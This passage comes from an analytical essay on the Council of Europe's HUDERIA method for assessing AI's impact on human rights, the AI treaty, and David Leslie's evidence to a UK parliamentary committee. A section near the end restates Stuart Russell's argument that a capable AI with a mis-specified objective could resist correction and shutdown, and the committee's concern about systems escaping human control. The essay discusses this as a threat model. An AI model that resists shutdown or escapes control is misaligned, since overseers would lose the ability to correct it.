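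**The mitigation plan** sets out what to do about the harms and who is responsible. It ranks the options by preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The city could avoid wrongful suspensions by never letting the system stop a payment, or mitigate them by having a caseworker check each suspension first. If a family had already lost its income, the city could restore the payments with arrears and compensate the family for losses it could not undo. The plan also covers access to remedies, including giving people enough clear information to use their rights.

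In **iterative review**, the organisation repeats the assessment until it retires the system. A new data source, a change in benefits law or a shift in who claims benefits could each be a reason to reassess the system.

### What changed after 2021

The biggest change is that the final method has no formula. The text suggests that users consider a way of combining the four variables, such as a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. The authorities or, where applicable, the project team choose whether the approach is quantitative, qualitative or mixed. Users may take account of both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. This is the problem in the welfare example, but the text does not explain how to weigh one against the other.

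The COBRA resources show the same shift. In the 2021 questionnaire, a system that affected more than 100,000 people triggered a major risk factor. In the new version, teams state how many people the system could affect, guided by examples instead of thresholds. The examples range from a chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees to a government identity platform covering more than 50 million people. They will help careful teams, but they are easier to get around than thresholds for a team that wants a low rating.

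Probability also has a bigger role in the final method. The 2021 impact assessment put severity first, but users now set priorities by relative probability and severity together. A city that follows the method could put widespread paperwork ahead of a less likely loss of homes, even at the detailed stage. However, users now consider reversibility from the start, which should help the families.

The mitigation plan, which used to be part of the impact assessment, has replaced the assurance case as one of the four elements. The plan still records measures and responsibilities, but the 2021 framework also expected a team to show outsiders, with evidence, that its claims about the system were justified. HUDERAF also recommended comprehensive engagement for every high-risk system, whereas the final method only suggests considering it.

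Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because governments had to agree on a method that would work under different legal systems and for organisations of very different sizes. Dropping the numbers also seems defensible, since the 2021 formula could put harms in the wrong order. The lack of any minimum is harder to defend, because two cities could assess the same welfare system, reach opposite conclusions and both say they had followed HUDERIA.

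The proposed method could instead have used common levels without numbers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded researchers that uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. This appears to be the method in Mantelero's (2026) advice note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. Mantelero also mapped existing law for CAHAI, and Leslie's team had adapted some of its 2021 scales from his earlier work. The note is only advice, but it shows that assessors can share a scale without adding up scores.

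### The missing resources

The method relies on supporting resources that the committees had not finished when the Council of Europe published it in February 2026. It refers readers to a guide on roles and responsibilities, questions for identifying the most relevant stakeholders, and examples of ways to engage them. According to a note at each reference, the new technologies committee, CDNET, would develop and adopt the material during 2026. The CAI had also considered a COBRA resource labelled D but left it out, so the published set skips from C to E.

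CDNET took up this work at its first meeting, in April 2026. Leslie attended as an invited expert and gave input on three of the planned components, so he was still contributing to the method more than four years after he presented HUDERAF. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting describes how far each component had got:

- **Stakeholder engagement:** Members discussed a full draft and sent it back for revision. Some wanted more on what is distinctive about AI, and others wanted more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly. They planned to examine the new version in writing.
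- **Roles and responsibilities:** There was only a discussion paper. The committee asked for a draft that it could adopt at its next plenary.
- **Procurement guidelines and a report on compatibility with other frameworks:** Each went to an online working group.
- **Templates:** The committee postponed these until the other parts were further along.

The next plenary was due on 21-23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's page *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* lists the meeting but no decisions from it, so it is unclear whether the committee has adopted the guide on roles or the revised engagement text. The delay matters most for organisations with little expertise. HUDERAF came with forms for every stage, and the plan was to turn them into a single digital platform. In April the committee welcomed a proposal for an online HUDERIA tool, but a small city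 council that wants a ready-made form for the whole process may have to wait.

### Trials and training

Ukraine hosted a pilot of the method in 2024-2025. Leslie co-wrote the published account, so it is a useful report from people who know the method well, but not an independent evaluation.

The Council of Europe also trains people to use HUDERIA through the HUDERIA Academy, which it launched on 16 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. Participants spend two days applying the stages of the method to a model case. The partner organisation proposes the case, and the Council of Europe and the Turing Institute develop it, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy*. The case must be relevant to the participants but too generic to be identified with a particular country.

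A more specialised version for health was in preparation in April 2026, with the OECD as a partner. According to the funding website fundsforNGOs, another version, for local and regional authorities, was meant to take one elected official and one member of staff from each of 20 authorities. Pairing elected officials with staff is sensible because a zero question, such as whether to use AI on benefit claimants at all, is partly a political decision.

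Practitioners give their views in a separate series of meetings, the HUDERIA Platform. The first was planned for 20 to 25 technical experts in June 2025, so that people who build and deploy AI systems could comment on how practical the method is (the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*). At the second, in February 2026, participants discussed the COBRA resources under the Chatham House Rule, which prevents them from revealing who said what.

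Interest in the method is growing. Several organisations that applied to observe CDNET said they use HUDERIA or draw on it, and Egypt and South Korea spoke of aligning their national approaches with models like it. But training on a generic case mainly shows whether people can follow the steps. To find out whether the method prevents harm, someone, preferably not one of its designers, would have to compare assessments with what the systems later did.

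### What a state has to do with it

States that join the treaty can use all of HUDERIA, parts of it, another framework or their own method, as long as they meet the requirements of Article 16.

The Council of Europe goes further in the published text, stating that HUDERIA is not an aid to interpreting the treaty and, in the preface to the COBRA resources, that it is "not a means for implementing" the treaty. Yet the organisation's publicity for the Academy describes the method as a way to "operationalise the principles" of the same treaty. The two statements are only just compatible, since a tool can help a state put principles into practice without having legal force. A state does not breach the treaty merely by skipping stakeholder engagement under HUDERIA, and it cannot prove compliance by completing every step.

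Even if its country joined the treaty, the city with the welfare system would have to use HUDERIA only if the national government required it. Leslie has called for compulsory assessments, and any state could introduce them by writing HUDERIA, or a stricter version of it, into law.

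## What Leslie has said about the treaty and about AI risk

Leslie wants the law to require the kind of assessment his team designed. He argued for this on 2 July 2025 before the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that was starting an inquiry into AI. The other witness was Ravi Naik, legal director of the law firm AWO, who brings cases about how governments and technology companies use data. Members and witnesses had not had the chance to correct the transcript of the hearing, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025).

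Leslie has also written about the treaty with Sofia Klymchuk, who advises a Ukrainian deputy minister on AI policy. Their article is undated, but it mentions events of August 2025, so they finished it after the hearing.

### The treaty and the UK's part in it

When Baroness Kennedy asked whether the law could protect human rights from AI, Leslie replied that the treaty had already put countries on a path towards that. The Council of Europe had spent six years working out how to govern AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He said the treaty had "in a sense codified" guidelines for assessing risks in advance, and that HUDERIA put them into practice.

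"Codified" is too strong a word, because the treaty lists what an assessment should consider but leaves the method to each state, and HUDERIA is not binding. The treaty was not in force when Leslie spoke, and it still isn't. It gives the UK a direction and some general duties, but Parliament would have to write most of the rules.

Leslie and Klymchuk's article *From Treaty to Practice* is more enthusiastic. It calls Ukraine's pilot of HUDERIA "a blueprint for making the Convention actionable" and praises the "inclusive negotiations" behind the treaty, without mentioning that the CAI kept civil society out of its drafting group. But Leslie and Klymchuk accept that the method's real test will be how it works in very different settings. They say it still needs regular reassessment, money for consulting people, examples that show how severe a harm is for each group, and tools that link it to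 other laws. Companies in the pilot had asked for such examples and for help with the EU's AI Act.

Ukraine's ministry has since added HUDERIA to the "menu" of its AI Sandbox, a programme in which companies can test their systems. If companies can choose from the menu, this falls short of the legal duty that Leslie recommended to the UK.

Leslie told the committee that the UK had played "a central role" in developing the treaty's principles, and pointed to how closely they match the UK's own. A 2023 government white paper had set out general principles, such as fairness and safety, for each regulator to apply in its own field. The similarity is weak evidence of influence. As Leslie also told the committee, ideas about AI principles had been converging for five to ten years, so the two lists would probably look alike whoever wrote them. His experience of the negotiations is stronger evidence,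 though as the UK's former member he is not a neutral judge.

Leslie traced the UK's head start to its early investment in responsible innovation in 2016 and 2017. He said that, with world politics and economics changing, the country needed to take "a hard look in the mirror" and work out how to keep its lead.

Ratifying the treaty would be an obvious way to do that, but the UK has only signed it. In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, who wrote the foreword to the Turing Institute's primer, asked in the House of Lords when the government would ratify. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the treaty is flexible and creates no new human rights obligations. The treaty's drafters say much the same. But if ratifying requires so little of the UK, it is hard to see why it should take more than two years.

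### Laws that nobody enforces

Leslie thought the UK could act without waiting for new legislation. He called it "one of the scandals of the last few years" that the country had not enforced its existing laws on data protection, intellectual property and monopolies. While studying how generative AI affects creative workers, his team had come across companies extracting people's voice data to generate synthetic voices. He said large companies could often behave this way with impunity because they have far more knowledge and money than consumers or regulators.

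Naik agreed that data protection rights are strong in theory and hard to use. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lacks the resources to pursue every complaint to the end. But Naik also had evidence of gaps in the law itself. In work for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, AWO had assessed how well people would be protected in four hypothetical uses of AI. Naik showed the committee a table of the results, with many ratings of poor protection and few of good protection.

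If the main problem were enforcement, a government could reasonably fund its regulators better and do without the treaty, much as the Dutch delegation had wanted new liability rules only where there were demonstrated gaps. Leslie's answer is that the treaty and better enforcement go together. He described the assessments as part of learning how to enforce existing law. A regulator investigating discrimination would find it easier to apply equality law if the developer had recorded how it chose and tested its data.

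### What a new law should require

At the end of the hearing, the chair, Lord Alton, asked both witnesses what an AI bill should contain. Leslie wanted transparency and accountability from start to finish, for both public bodies and companies, and compulsory advance assessment of risks and impacts.

Leslie thinks AI is unusual because it does work that would otherwise take a thinking person but can't be responsible for the result as a person could. In his view, the responsibility has to rest with the people who decide which problem to solve, how to turn a goal into something measurable, and how to judge success, so he wants a record of those decisions as well as an explanation of the system's output. He called transparency and accountability "low-hanging fruits" for legislators, because a duty to document decisions applies to any type of AI and doesn't need rewriting when the technology changes.

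Leslie used an example about bias to argue for assessing AI systems in advance. A developer might test a system and find it 80% accurate overall, when it is 98% accurate for one demographic group and 40% accurate for another. (These figures average about 80% if roughly seven in ten of the people tested belong to the first group.) A developer who never separates the groups will not notice the difference, and the second group will suffer the errors once the system is in use. Leslie concluded that auditing AI after its release "will never address the root causes" of harm.

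"Never" seems too strong. Naik reminded the committee of the Dutch welfare system that led to false accusations of fraud, where the data protection regulator found the flaws after the system was in use. Leslie also admitted that bias is almost impossible to remove beforehand from the enormous datasets behind generative AI, since a stereotype can arise from the data as a whole, with no single item to delete. An early assessment of such a system can reveal a problem but not fix it. His team's method therefore repeats the assessment throughout a system's life.

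Naik objected to the phrase about fruit. Accountability is "a very difficult challenge", he said, because regulators struggle to act and going to court is hard. Suing a private company can cost seven figures, which few people can risk even when their lawyers work for free. Transparency isn't simple either, since members of the public, regulators and parliamentary committees need different information.

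Leslie did not answer this at the time, but some of his later remarks partly answer it. He argued that the law should create conditions that prevent companies from misusing data, and rely less on individuals seeking redress. He also wanted developers, while designing a system, to plan remedies with the people it might affect.

Leslie and Naik were partly talking about different things. Leslie mostly used "accountability" to mean tracing who made which decision, while Naik used it to mean a remedy for someone the decision has harmed. Leslie is probably right that the record-keeping duty is easier to legislate for. But unless somebody can afford to use the record, it will do little for a person who loses a benefit, so I don't think the gap in accountability, in Naik's sense, is easy to close.

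### The criticism of artificial general intelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP on the committee, had mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Leslie returned to the subject unprompted and warned that he would speak strongly. He said researchers who had examined claims about AGI had generally found them unscientific, vague and misleading.

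He accused people who see an independent intelligence emerging in language models of the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase for the error of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. "Agency does not pop out of the ground like a mushroom," Leslie told the committee. In his view, a language model is a statistical model of text that predicts which words come next. He thinks it may be very useful, but that people who attribute agency or an identity to it have mistaken a mathematical technique for a being.

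He also argued that anthropologists, neuroscientists and developmental psychologists would all give a much richer account of general intelligence than the technology industry does. He said that people acquire common sense and practical judgement by having bodies, acting in the world and living among others, and that the "small slice" of experience in written language does not contain this.

Sobel asked Leslie whether he was saying that AGI could never emerge. Leslie did not tell Parliament that it was impossible. He replied that the problem is the way people talk about AGI, and that nobody should be making predictions.

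Most of this is a claim about concepts. Someone can accept that a language model has no experiences, no rights and nothing like a human mind, and still expect it to do most of a programmer's job. It is less clear whether Leslie's remark about common sense and judgement is also a claim about concepts. Performance tests could prove him wrong if he meant that models cannot do work that takes practical judgement, but not if he meant that they lack the understanding people get from living.

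Models have kept improving on such tests since he spoke. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length was about an hour for the best models, on mostly software tasks, and had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that progress on skills relevant to AI research was still fast.

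This does not affect the conceptual claim, but it is evidence against the idea that learning from text would prevent the systems from doing longer and harder tasks. "Predicting the next word" describes part of how a model works and implies no obvious limit on what it can do. The description also leaves out much of how models learn, because developers now also train them by trial and error on whole tasks.

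### The reply about loss of control

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of very capable AI, and the best version of their argument doesn't need the concept that Leslie attacks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from competence and doesn't depend on consciousness. A system that is good at choosing actions to achieve an objective will, for almost any objective, do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. If its developers have specified the objective slightly wrongly, a sufficiently capable system could therefore resist correction without wanting anything in the human sense, just as a chess program defends its king without caring about it.

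This argument assumes that trained systems pursue objectives persistently and in new situations. Whether they do is a question about their behavior, and calling them statistical tools doesn't answer it. The charge of misplaced concreteness doesn't apply, because the argument doesn't require the systems to have a body, an inner life or a claim to rights.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety at the University of Louisville. The session opened with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could redesign itself ever faster and leave humans behind. METR's findings are relevant to this warning because it tests AI on tasks that matter for AI research.

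Leslie also said that people in the technology industry argue for removing reasonable regulation by invoking a race in which China will get AGI if the West does not. He blamed the race, too, for an irresponsible rush to build data centres without enough thought for the environment. This could be true even if AGI is possible and close. But talk of very powerful AI can also push legislators towards regulation. Sobel, who told Leslie at the hearing that he too was sceptical of AGI, wanted it heavily regulated, and he has since used the prospect of superintelligence to argue for a ban.

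### AI agents and weapons

Leslie does think AI can cause harm. He urged the committee to look closely at AI agents, systems that act in the world on someone's behalf. In his example, a person browsing social media starts talking to somebody who seems to share their interests but is really a chatbot that someone has tailored to them. The chatbot sympathises, sends private messages and gradually strengthens or changes their opinions. Leslie said that agents make this kind of manipulation very cheap, and that it was coming if it had not already arrived.

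The example fits Leslie's view of AI, because the hostile intention belongs to the person who built the chatbot. But the chatbot also pursued a goal effectively over many exchanges without any lived experience, which is most of what Russell's argument requires.

Sobel asked who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon massacred a village. Leslie instead explained why militaries are building such weapons so fast. He said that speed is an advantage in battle, so armed forces use AI to make lethal decisions faster, and the need for speed then becomes an excuse for avoiding controls. He also spoke of drone swarms and of what some people see as an "Oppenheimer moment" for AI. Naik was less pessimistic about liability, and pointed out that the laws of war are quite good at assigning responsibility when a weapon acts for a state.

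The treaty does not cover national defence, so it would do little about this danger. A state could ratify it, carry out every assessment Leslie recommends and still build the drones.

### What the committee concluded

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, by then chaired by Sobel, published its report on 14 September 2026. The members found the law on AI "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. They want the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's treaty, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

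"Full effect" leaves open which of the treaty's two options for private companies the UK would choose. The committee's other proposals point towards the stricter option, because they would put duties on companies throughout the supply chain, including those that design the systems.

Several of the committee's proposals resemble what Leslie had asked for. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) lists mandatory transparency throughout a system's life and a duty to take care over human rights when designing, developing or deploying it. The committee also complained that UK law mostly applies once a system is in use, and that regulators cannot test systems before release. But it received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, so the resemblance doesn't show that Leslie persuaded it.

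The members went further than he had on other points. They want high-risk systems to need approval before anyone can supply or use them, and they want to ban some uses outright, which the treaty does not do. Rijo reports that the ban would also cover very powerful systems, "such as Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence", that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

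Leslie's criticism is useful here because a law that banned "general intelligence" would invite long arguments about what the term means. The committee's wording partly avoids this problem by referring to the harm a system could do and whether people could still control it. Both are hard to measure, but at least they concern what the system can do.

On 8 September, Sobel had introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The next debate on the bill was due on 13 November.

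The government had two months to answer the committee's report. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group, which had given evidence to the inquiry, has since joined others in writing to the prime minister and the AI minister to complain.
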